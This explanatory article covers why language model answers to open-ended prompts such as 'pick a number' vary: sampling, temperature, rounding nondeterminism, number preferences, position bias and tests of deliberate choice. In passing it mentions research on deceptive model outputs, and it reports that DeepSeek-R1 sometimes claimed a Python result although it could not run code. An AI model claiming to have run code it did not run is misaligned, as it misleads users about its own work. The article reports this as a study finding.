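# Deliberate choice and sampling variation in language model answers to prompts with several valid answers

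## What a varying answer can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to follow instructions. Many requests to an assistant have one right answer, but a request for a random number, a favourite animal or a list of great scientists is an underdetermined prompt, which several different answers would satisfy equally well. Something other than the wording must determine the answer, and researchers use these prompts to find out what. It could be a tendency the model acquired in training, a commitment already in place before the answer appeared, a response to reasons, or a random draw. In related experiments, researchers ask the model afterwards why it answered as it did and check whether its explanation describes what produced the answer.

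Suppose someone sends "pick a number from 1 to 10" to the same model four times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets back 7, 7, 3 and 7. Because of how a model turns a prompt into a reply, these four replies are weak evidence that the model prefers 7 and no evidence that it decided against 7 the third time.

### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes how a model produces each token. The network's weights, which are fixed after training, turn the text so far into an internal state (a long list of numbers). From that state, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities.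 The decoder, a procedure outside the network, then selects one token, which is added to the text, and the step repeats.

The conversion formula is the softmax. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a decoder setting, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the formula leaves the model's own probabilities as they are, and these make up the model distribution. A lower temperature sharpens them and a higher one flattens them. Here is an invented case in which only three numbers have any real chance:

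| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Most chat systems then sample the next token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1. At $T = 1$, a number below 0.665 gives a 7, a number from 0.665 to 0.910 gives a 3, and anything higher gives a 5. The number generator is deterministic and starts from a seed, so anyone who controls the seed, the model and the machine can replay the third run and get the same 3 every time. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

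Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. One method, top-p truncation, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With that share at 0.8 and the temperature at 0.5, only the 7 in the table is kept. A 3 would then never appear, however many times the model is run, even though the scores are the same.

A tally of answers is therefore a poor guide to the model distribution. Three 7s and one 3, in any order, turn up in about 29% of sets of four runs at $T = 1$ and about 31% at $T = 0.5$, so four such replies give almost no evidence of which setting was used. Ansari (2026) makes the same objection to sampled data in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of number choice in 18 lines of models, arguing that a histogram of answers mixes the probabilities the model assigns with the effects of the decoder. Ansari avoids the problem by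 computing the probability of each number directly, which requires access to the model's scores.

A single figure for how spread out a distribution is comes from its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. Ten equally likely numbers would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten options. The distribution in the table has an entropy of 1.20 bits at $T = 1$ and 0.64 bits at $T = 0.5$.

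In each of the four runs, the network read the same text with the same weights, so its state and scores were the same until the decoder selected a token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a paper on when misleading output is evidence of a deceptive process, concludes that a difference that first arises at this selection cannot show that the model held different hidden choices beforehand. If the 3 came from the draw, nothing inside the network distinguished the third run from the other three until the 3 was part of the text.

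Shkolnikov also measured how much sampled output can differ from the answer a model scores highest. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a factual record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether it contained more than five. Shkolnikov compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" before sampling. False answers appeared even where the true answer had scored higher. With its usual truncation, the sampler could still pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and in 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, and about one in five sampled answers in those cases was false. In the remaining cases, truncation had removed the false answer. So a rare answer is not necessarily one the model scored highest, and an answer that never appears may still have had some probability.

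All of this assumes that the model received the same text each time, which a user often cannot check. An application may add instructions, stored memories or search results that the user never sees, and Hydari and Iqbal treat these as a separate source of variation. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning also consists of sampled tokens and can vary between runs. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state, where the answer depends on whether the reasoning begins by putting the year at 2021 or 2024. In such a model, the four runs may have diverged long before they reached the number, and their internal states differ from the first differing token onwards.

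### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but on ordinary servers they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000-token replies came in 80 different versions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

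The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds, so the reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. Many people had blamed the graphics chips, whose processors work in parallel and might finish in a different order each time, but He and colleagues showed that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits on every repeat. When they rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

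Other engineers have accepted this explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that builds on the rewritten routines, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. In the experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy replies changed with the type and number of chips as well as with the batch. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation in the leading token's probability close to zero.

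Rounding errors matter only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the rest of the recipe then depends on which word is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors by running the same questions 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests. For about 90% of the token probabilities recorded, the highest and lowest values were less than 0.01% apart. For roughly 1%, the gap reached 5%. The gaps were larger for tokens with middling probabilities, because the softmax is almost flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. Fu and colleagues also note that temperature stretches or squeezes the probabilities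 but keeps their order, whereas rounding can change it.

Ansari found the same pattern for numbers after running the same weights on two machines with different number formats. The greedy answer was the same on both machines in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, the machines gave different numbers.

In the table above, 7 leads 3 by 42 percentage points, far too much for rounding to overturn. If a model with those scores returned a 3 at temperature zero, a difference in the hidden text would be a more likely cause than rounding. Rounding can more easily change a long reply or a long stretch of reasoning, because these contain hundreds of tokens and a near-tie at just one of them is enough.

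Outside researchers cannot always turn off a model's random sampling to check whether its answers still vary. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature or truncation setting a user sends. Researchers studying that model from outside can count its answers but cannot turn off the sampling.

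### What makes a prompt underdetermined

Not every prompt that gets varying answers suits this kind of experiment. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) are concerned that models show users too few of the valid answers to a question. They start by asking what makes an answer valid, why there is more than one, and how many there are. These three questions also apply well to this kind of experiment.

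A prompt can have several valid answers because it is ambiguous or because a single reading allows more than one. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has several defensible answers because it doesn't specify the kind of diversity. Once a reader settles on languages or species, fewer answers are defensible, perhaps only one. If a model answers "Africa" in one run and "Asia" in the next, it may have interpreted the question differently each time. "Pick a number from 1 to 10" has one plain reading and ten equally valid answers, so it is a better prompt for testing how a model selects among them.

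The answers should also be easy to count. If the answer is a number or a choice between two words, nobody has to decide what counts as the same answer. A request for a poem about AI has unlimited valid replies, and a researcher can compare them only after sorting them by theme or style, which requires judgment. A request to write about a famous physicist falls between these two cases. Kirsten and colleagues compared models' answers with a Wikipedia list and found that, across 100 samples, models named only about 6% of the people on it.

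Researchers need to measure a model's default answer, the one it gives in most runs, before they can say whether an answer such as 3 departs from it. A few runs are not enough to measure it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked for a random integer from 1 to 10 in 200 separate calls, answered 7 in 97% of them. Even at that rate, about one in nine sets of four runs would contain some other number. Four 7s in a row would prove little, since a model that answers 7 only 70% of the time would produce them in about a quarter of attempts. A measured default also applies only to the wording and order of options used, so researchers have to vary both before they attribute it to the model.

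A tally of varying answers can look the same whether a prompt has several valid answers or the model does not know the one right answer. If asked for the year in which an obscure painter died, a model may give answers scattered over a couple of decades, though only one is right. Researchers distinguish this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the task or the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no extra information would let a model improve on a 50% probability of heads. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may know the answer to a question and still give several valid responses.

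One way to test this is to add the painter's biography to the prompt, which should narrow the answers to one year. No document could do the same for the number, unless it included an instruction that changed the task. The two kinds of variation are not always this easy to separate, and according to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the two-way division is too crude for language models. For example, a model may list only a few physicists because it settles on a few names or because it learned little about the others.

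### Three meanings of "deliberate"

People who ask whether a model meant its answer may have different things in mind, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest evidence of deliberate choice is a stable bias toward one answer in the model's distribution. If 7 is much more probable than other answers, and remains so when the researcher rewords the prompt, the bias comes from the model and not the decoder. But a bias doesn't require intention, since a loaded die has one too. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins to complete a pair of statements, one about whether it will trade on inside information and one about whether it will admit to doing so. With fair coins, it produces the combination "will trade" and "will not admit it" a quarter of the time. If each coin is instead weighted to fall the incriminating way 90% of the time, that combination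 comes up 81% of the time, so the machine is more consistent but still has no intention.

A stronger meaning of choice is commitment, in which an internal or written state present before the answer determines what the answer will be. A model that writes "I'll go with 3" in its reasoning and then replies 3 has a written commitment. An internal commitment would be part of the network's state, and can be tested by altering that state and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If the preceding tokens are the same in every run, any internal commitment is also the same (rounding aside), so it might explain the 7s but not why one run gave 3 instead. A commitment that differs between runs of the same prompt requires an earlier difference between those runs, which in practice is usually an earlier sampled token.

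The most demanding meaning of deliberate choice is selection that responds to reasons. Shkolnikov draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who distinguished a reason that merely makes an action look sensible from the reason for which someone performed it, which helped cause the action. A researcher can test for this kind of selection by changing the reason and keeping everything else the same. If a model picked 7, for example, adding to the prompt that numbers above 5 are already taken should make it pick a number from 1 to 5. The change has to follow from the meaning of the added sentence, because merely reordering the options can also change a model's answers, and that isn't a response to a reason.

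Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the result, but the model never produced the requested mixture. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Someone who saw only the 200 A answers might have taken them as a sign of a firm preference.

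A spread distribution can still reflect a reason given in the prompt. If the prompt asks for an even number from 1 to 10 and the model divides its probability equally among 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the entropy is 2.32 bits, well over half the maximum for ten options. Yet the prompt's requirement has ruled out every odd number, which is all it could do, and sampling only decides among the even ones. Similarly, a person who sees no difference between two cinema seats and tosses a coin to choose one is still acting for reasons.

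A model can also settle on an answer before it replies, even if its answers vary across runs. For example, a model might write one of the ten numbers in its reasoning, each equally often, and then copy it into the reply. Over many runs, the replies would have 3.32 bits of entropy, the maximum for ten options. Within any one run, the entropy at the last step would be zero, because the reasoning already contains the number. A researcher who counted replies and one who read the final probabilities would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. To test whether the written number determines the reply, they would have to stop a run after the reasoning, change the number from 3 to 8, for instance, and let the run continue.

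## Asking for a random number

Ansari's October 2026 study uses a prompt that asks for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit N, with only the number as the reply. It calculates the probability of each answer instead of counting samples.

### Calculating the distribution

A number may take several tokens to write, and a model can usually write it in more than one way. Many models have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front. To find the probability of 17, Ansari multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens in each spelling, multiplies the result by the probability that the model then stops, and adds up the two spellings:

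$$P(n)=\sum_{v\in S(n)}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{prompt},v_{<i})\Big]\times P(\text{stop}\mid \text{prompt},v)$$

Here $S(n)$ is the set of spellings of the number $n$, $v_i$ is the $i$-th token of spelling $v$, and $v_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

The formula needs the stop factor because 1 is also the beginning of 17. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and starts with "1" with probability 0.30. After the "1", it stops with probability 0.10 and adds a "7" with probability 0.60. After "17", it stops with probability 0.95. The answer 1 has probability 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the answer 17 has probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.171. Without the stop factor, the figures would be 0.30 and 0.18, which add up to more than 0.30, the total probability of all answers that begin with 1.

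Some of the probability goes to replies that aren't bare numbers. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, most often opens with "Sure", and at N = 30 only 21% of its probability goes to a number on its own. Ansari rescales the probabilities of the valid numbers so that they add up to 1, and leaves out models that give a bare number less than 10% of the time.

To measure how far the result is from an even spread, Ansari uses the total variation distance,

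$$TV=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{N}\right|$$

with the rescaled probabilities as $P(n)$. Take a model that chooses from 1 to 5 with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. An even spread would give each number 0.2, so the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 1, and half of that is 0.5. In other words, half of the probability would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution uniform. A uniform distribution has a distance of 0, and one that always gives the same answer has the maximum, $1-1/N$, which is 0.8 for five numbers and about 0.967 for thirty.

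Ansari checked the calculation against 5,000 replies sampled from Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The model's most likely number, 15, had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid replies. The two figures agree well, but the check covers only one model and one prompt format.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The study covers 18 lines of open-weight models, five values of N (5, 10, 20, 30 and 100) and 29 decoder settings. The settings are greedy decoding and every combination of seven temperatures with four truncation rules. Ansari could apply them all to the same stored scores without rerunning the models.

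For most of these lines, the developer has released both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is the base model after further training as an assistant. Fifteen such pairs gave usable answers. Because a base model only continues text, Ansari showed it two sample questions with answers before the real question. The tuned model got the question in its usual chat format, with "Answer:" placed at the start of its reply as if the model had written it (a prefill), so that both models had to produce a number at the same point.

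In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. These are five of the pairs at N = 30:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Top number, base | Top number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

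The tuned gemma-3-4b gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, so sampling almost always returns it. Its base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share. In Qwen3-1.7B, the base model gave 17 more than five times its even share, but tuning almost eliminated it in favour of 15. Across the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five. Tuning therefore concentrates the answers, but not on the same number in every model, and nobody could have predicted the tuned model's number from the base model's.

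Some numbers, however, are underrepresented almost everywhere. Base models gave multiples of 10 (leaving out N itself) 0.92 to 1.12 times as often as an even spread would. Tuned models gave them only 0.12 times as often at N = 20, 0.06 at N = 30 and 0.00 at N = 100. The N = 100 result is the strongest evidence because it covers nine numbers, whereas the N = 20 result covers only the number 10. Base models already gave the two ends, 1 and N, only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them.

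West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already reported from sampled answers that base models are more random than tuned ones, which produce too many 7s. Ansari's calculation shows that a decoder with ordinary truncation accounts for little of this pattern. The table gives the distance from uniform of each model's own distribution, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. When Ansari applied top-p truncation (p = 0.95) at the same temperature, the distance rose by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082. Tuning had raised it by between 0.115 and 0.831.

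The decoder can still matter in individual cases. On one of Ansari's two machines, the same truncation at a temperature of 0.7 raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely answer from 0.579 to 0.799 and cut the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. On the other machine, it left 11 possible answers.

Ansari acknowledges that the base and tuned models saw different prompts in the comparison, and that the sample answers shown to the base models, 4 and 9, may have encouraged variety. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model. They tested each mixture on five tasks, including a fair coin and an even choice from 1 to 5, and measured its distance from the requested distribution. For Qwen2.5, the average distance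 was 0.198 with none of the weight difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. For OLMo-2, the corresponding distances were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. Further training doesn't always increase the distance, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, without instructions, averaged 0.168.

Ansari's figures have other limits. None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). All are open-weight, because companies don't publish the full scores of their closed models. The calculation also leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a single token for "17". Each probability is therefore a lower bound, and Ansari did not measure how much is missing. The Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but Ansari switched this off because otherwise no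 number could appear at the point of measurement. The evidence for larger models, and for models that reason, comes from counting answers.

### Counting the answers of other models

Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made the largest of these counts in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asking six models for a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. The study used seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination and 75,600 in total. The usual favourites were 3 and 4 in the smallest range, 5 and 7 in the middle one, and 37, 47 and 73 in the largest. Ansari's tuned models had similar favourites in the two smaller ranges. Of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, 30 had 3 as their most likely answer at N = 5, and 28 had 7 at N = 10. At N = 100, the most common favourite was 42, but in only 13 of the 33 combinations.

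The language of the prompt clearly affected how varied the answers were. At the highest temperature, 2.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in newer models. They wrote 100 text tasks in which a model had to choose at random among equivalent options, and ran each 50 times with reasoning suppressed. Their randomness index is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means an even spread. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.784 in English and 0.179 in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the minimum in both, at 0.111 and 0.094.

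Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 200 calls for each kind of request. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of them. It called heads in 85% of coin flips and picked G in 47% of its random letters. Other models had other favourites on the same range of 1 to 100:

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
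| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

Two of these results don't fit Ansari's pattern. DeepSeek's favourite was 1, an end of the range, which the small tuned models almost never gave. GPT-5.4 spread its answers much more widely than the rest, so a tuned model need not have a strong favourite.

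Raising the temperature often does little because the gap between the answers' scores can be very large. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's. At a temperature of 1, B would come up about once in 2.5 million draws. At 2, the highest temperature the service allows, B would come up about once in 1,600. Producing the requested mixture would require a temperature of around 17.

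One of Coronado-Blázquez's six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning was often long, with up to 40 candidate numbers in a single call. In about half the calls, the model proposed converting a word into a number. In more than 60%, it proposed running a Python function, sometimes reporting a result although it could not run code. In about 60%, it wrote that it was overcomplicating the task and then just named a number. Its answers were still far from evenly spread.

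The final answer also often differed from the number the model had settled on in its reasoning. In one call the model wrote that 45 seemed good, and in another that it would go with 53, but both times it gave a different number. These statements read like decisions but did not commit the model to an answer.

### Ruling out the favourite

Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to give its usual answer. With "Do not pick 42" in the prompt, it never picked 42 in 200 calls, but it answered 37 in 52% of them. When they excluded 7 from the range 1 to 10, the model answered 3 in 71% of calls. Answers varied more when they excluded the letter G. The most common answer was then K, which came up in only 16% of calls, and the model used 22 of the remaining 25 letters.

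The model stopped answering 42 because the prompt gave it a reason to. That reason doesn't explain why it answered 37 instead, since the instruction treats the other 99 numbers alike. In the original runs, about 22% of the answers were numbers other than 42. If 37 originally made up about 12% of all answers, then removing 42 and scaling up the rest would give it roughly 52%, and the instruction would have left the other numbers in the same proportions. If 37 was rarer than that, the instruction must also have changed the proportions among the remaining numbers.

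On either reading, 37 replaces one rote answer with another. It is the default answer to the new prompt, so a second user who typed the same words would probably get it too. An observer who knew only that GPT-4o usually answers 42 might take 37 as a sign of originality. When G was excluded, no single letter became the new default, so that case is a partial exception.

### Why people choose 7

People also choose 7 more often than chance would predict, and psychologists have explained this as a deliberate choice. For *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976), Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Of the 1,770 answers from this and three earlier studies, 28.4% were 7.

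Two further experiments described by the writer Ian Leslie count against the explanation that people choose 7 simply because they like it, perhaps for its association with luck or the days of the week. When the range was 6 to 15, only about 17% of people chose 7. The share was also about 17% when the range stayed at 0 to 9 but the experimenter casually added "like 7". In another comparison, 27.7% of people asked for a number in the twenties chose 27, but only 15.5% of those asked for one in the seventies chose 77, even though it has two sevens.

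Psotka and Kubovy concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 qualifies because the other digits look too obvious. The numbers 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and the rest belong to the familiar series 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9. Once the experimenter has said "like 7", 7 looks obvious too. On this account, people choose the number for reasons, even though they experience it as the first one that came to mind.

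Ansari compared the models with each part of this account:

| Kind of number | Do people avoid it, on this account? | Do base models? | Do tuned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the range | Yes | Partly | Almost completely |
| Even numbers | Yes | Slightly, at N = 100 | Clearly only at N = 100 |
| Midpoint | Yes | No | Slightly, at N = 100 |
| Multiples of 3 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Multiples of 10 | Not part of the account | No | Almost completely |

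Ansari could not tell whether models avoid multiples of 3 or prefer primes, because both would give nearly the same results. Once the even numbers, the multiples of 5 and the ends of the range are removed, the only non-primes left up to 30 are 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3.

How models treat round numbers may have a human parallel outside the 1976 account. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey in which a YouTube channel asked 200,000 people for a number from 1 to 100. Multiples of 10 were the least popular answers, and 37 and 73 were among the most popular.

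Leslie attributes the resemblance to models learning from text in which people pick 7, and then exaggerating the habit. The base models, which learned from ordinary text, partly support this, since 7 was the most likely answer at N = 10 in 11 of 16 cases. But their median distance from uniform was only 0.190, compared with 0.736 for tuned models, so most of the exaggeration came from later training. Human habits may have entered during that training through the examples developers used, but Ansari could not test this because the developers have not released them.

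Even a perfect match would not show that a model chooses 7 for the reason people do, because it could reproduce their choices without weighing how spontaneous an answer looks. The experiments with the range 6 to 15 and the phrase "like 7" are more informative, because changing the reason for choosing 7 changed people's choices. Researchers could run both on a model. The phrase would be a better test than "Do not pick 7", since it makes the number look obvious without forbidding it.

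The 28% for people and GPT-4o's 97% on the range 1 to 10 also measure different things. The human figure comes from many people who each answered once, and each might have repeated their own number on every fresh attempt. GPT-4o's figure comes from one model answering 200 times, starting afresh each time.

### Deriving the answer from a random string

A model with a strong favourite can still produce a nearly even spread if it first writes something unpredictable and then calculates its answer from that. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tells the model to write a random string of characters and then manipulate the string to make its choice. The model works out the method itself, and often adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides by the number of options and uses the remainder. For example, the characters in "k7Qz" have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to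 365. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, the model could divide by 10 and count remainders of 0, 1 and 2 as heads. Here the remainder is 5, so the answer is again tails.

Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 several such tasks, in ten rounds of 100 calls each. These are the average distances from the requested distribution, next to those of an ordinary random number generator:

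| Task | Plain request | With a random string | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Nine options, one of them favoured | 0.458 | 0.137 | 0.128 |

The generator's distances aren't zero because 100 draws rarely match a distribution exactly. The plain request also told the model to think carefully before answering, so the improvement didn't come from reasoning alone. GPT-4o improved as well. On the coin with 30% heads, its distance fell from 0.300 to 0.108. The distance of 0.300 means it had answered tails every time.

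The method works because many weak sources of randomness combine into a strong one. Suppose each character has an odd code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that a single character's code is odd then differs from that of a fair coin by 0.2. For the sum of $n$ character codes, the difference is $0.5 \times 0.4^n$, which is about 0.013 for four characters and 0.0003 for eight. Misaki and Akiba proved a general bound of this kind for independent characters, and a second for dependent characters, provided that none is too predictable.

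In practice, the arithmetic limits how well this works. On the task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.446 with strings of 8 characters to 0.141 with about 24, but rose to 0.264 with around 140, probably because the model made more mistakes in long calculations. Some small models did worse with the string than without it, even on a fair coin.

A similar method failed when Jang and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o. They told the model to draw a number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if it was below 0.70 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly but answered A every time, because all the numbers it wrote were between 0.23 and 0.65. Asking for a single random number had moved the original problem from the choice of answer to the choice of number. On two of the other tasks, the answer agreed with the number the model had written in fewer than 40% of calls, so the number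 did not determine the answer there.

The random string can fail in the same way if the model uses too little of it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. This usually did no harm because the model used the whole string. But in 50 calls it used only the first character to choose between heads and tails. The string began with 7 in 45 of those calls, and the model answered tails in 43 of the 45.

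The method's success shows that a model can understand and carry out the requested distribution even if it gives lopsided answers to a plain request. A tuned model puts most of its probability on one token when it names a number directly, but spreads it more widely over the characters of a string. According to Sakana AI's announcement, *String Seed of Thought*, the method needs no external random number generator. However, the decoder has one, and its draws make the string differ between two runs of the same prompt.

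Once the string and the method of calculation are written down, they determine the answer, unless the model makes a mistake. The string is then a written commitment specific to that run, because another run would have a different string. Misaki and Akiba also supplied a new string from outside the model for each call, and this also brought DeepSeek-R1's answers closer to the requested distribution. The prompt otherwise stayed the same, so the improvement is evidence that the model derives its answers from the string.

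## Choosing between two words and naming a character

Models asked to choose between two words often pick the one that comes first in the prompt. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) gave 42 models 30 pairs of everyday words, such as "sweet" and "bitter" or "river" and "forest", and asked them to choose one word from each. Each model saw every pair in both orders, ten times per order, at a temperature of 0.7. Alonso then repeated the whole set, adding before each question a sentence loosely related to one of the words, such as one about black coffee. Of the 48,316 usable answers, 60.4% were the word that came first.

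### Word or position

Imagine a model that always picks the first word. A researcher asks it to choose between "sweet" and "bitter" 20 times, ten times in each order:

| Order in the prompt | Answers "sweet" | Answers "bitter" |
|---|---|---|
| sweet or bitter | 10 | 0 |
| bitter or sweet | 0 | 10 |
| Both orders | 10 | 10 |

The model chose the first word all 20 times, although the bottom row looks like the result of fair coin flips. A fair coin lands the same way 20 times in a row only about once in 524,000 attempts. If the test had used only the first order, the model would have appeared to overwhelmingly prefer "sweet".

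Alonso's figures make it possible to separate the effect of position from the popularity of the words. Without the extra sentence, models chose the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time in the reverse order. The average, 67.5%, measures the effect of position when each word comes first equally often. The words that Alonso originally listed first were also somewhat more popular. Models chose them 75.8% of the time when they came first and 40.7% when they came second, or 58% on average. The headline figure of 60.4% is lower than 67.5% because it includes trials with the extra sentence, which often made models favour a particular word regardless of its position.

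The models chose "sweet" in 90.6% of the 802 answers across the two orders. Position alone would have produced about 50%, so here the models favoured the word itself. The relative influence of position and word preference varies by model. LFM2-24B-A2B, a small model from the company Liquid AI, chose the first word in 82.4% of its answers and showed almost no preference between the words themselves. Google's three Gemini models chose the first word 53.6% of the time on average and had the strongest word preferences of any company's models.

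Researchers can make the same separation item by item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of experiments in which models chose between two texts, counts an item as decided by content if the same text won in both orders, and by position if the winner changed. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The favored position also varied. GPT-3.5 chose the first text only 11% of the time in one set of film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time in a set of product descriptions, so no standard correction for position would work for both.

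### Ruling out chance

Suppose a different model answers "sweet" in 18 of 20 trials, nine times in each order. The probability that a fair coin would produce at least 18 heads is

$$P(X\ge 18)=\frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.0002$$

Eighteen answers of "bitter" would have been just as surprising, so the usual test doubles this probability to 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500. The researcher can reject the fair-coin hypothesis and conclude that the model leans towards "sweet" at that temperature and with that wording. The temperature affects the size of the lean. A model that gives "sweet" a probability of 70% at temperature 1 would answer "sweet" about 77% of the time at Alonso's setting of 0.7.

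The test doesn't show where the lean comes from. Alonso's data give little support to the simple explanation that models pick the word that is more common in English. The more common word won in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and a split at least that uneven occurs in about one in five sets of 30 coin tosses. Alonso notes that a subtler kind of frequency, such as how often a word appears in set phrases, could still explain the preferences.

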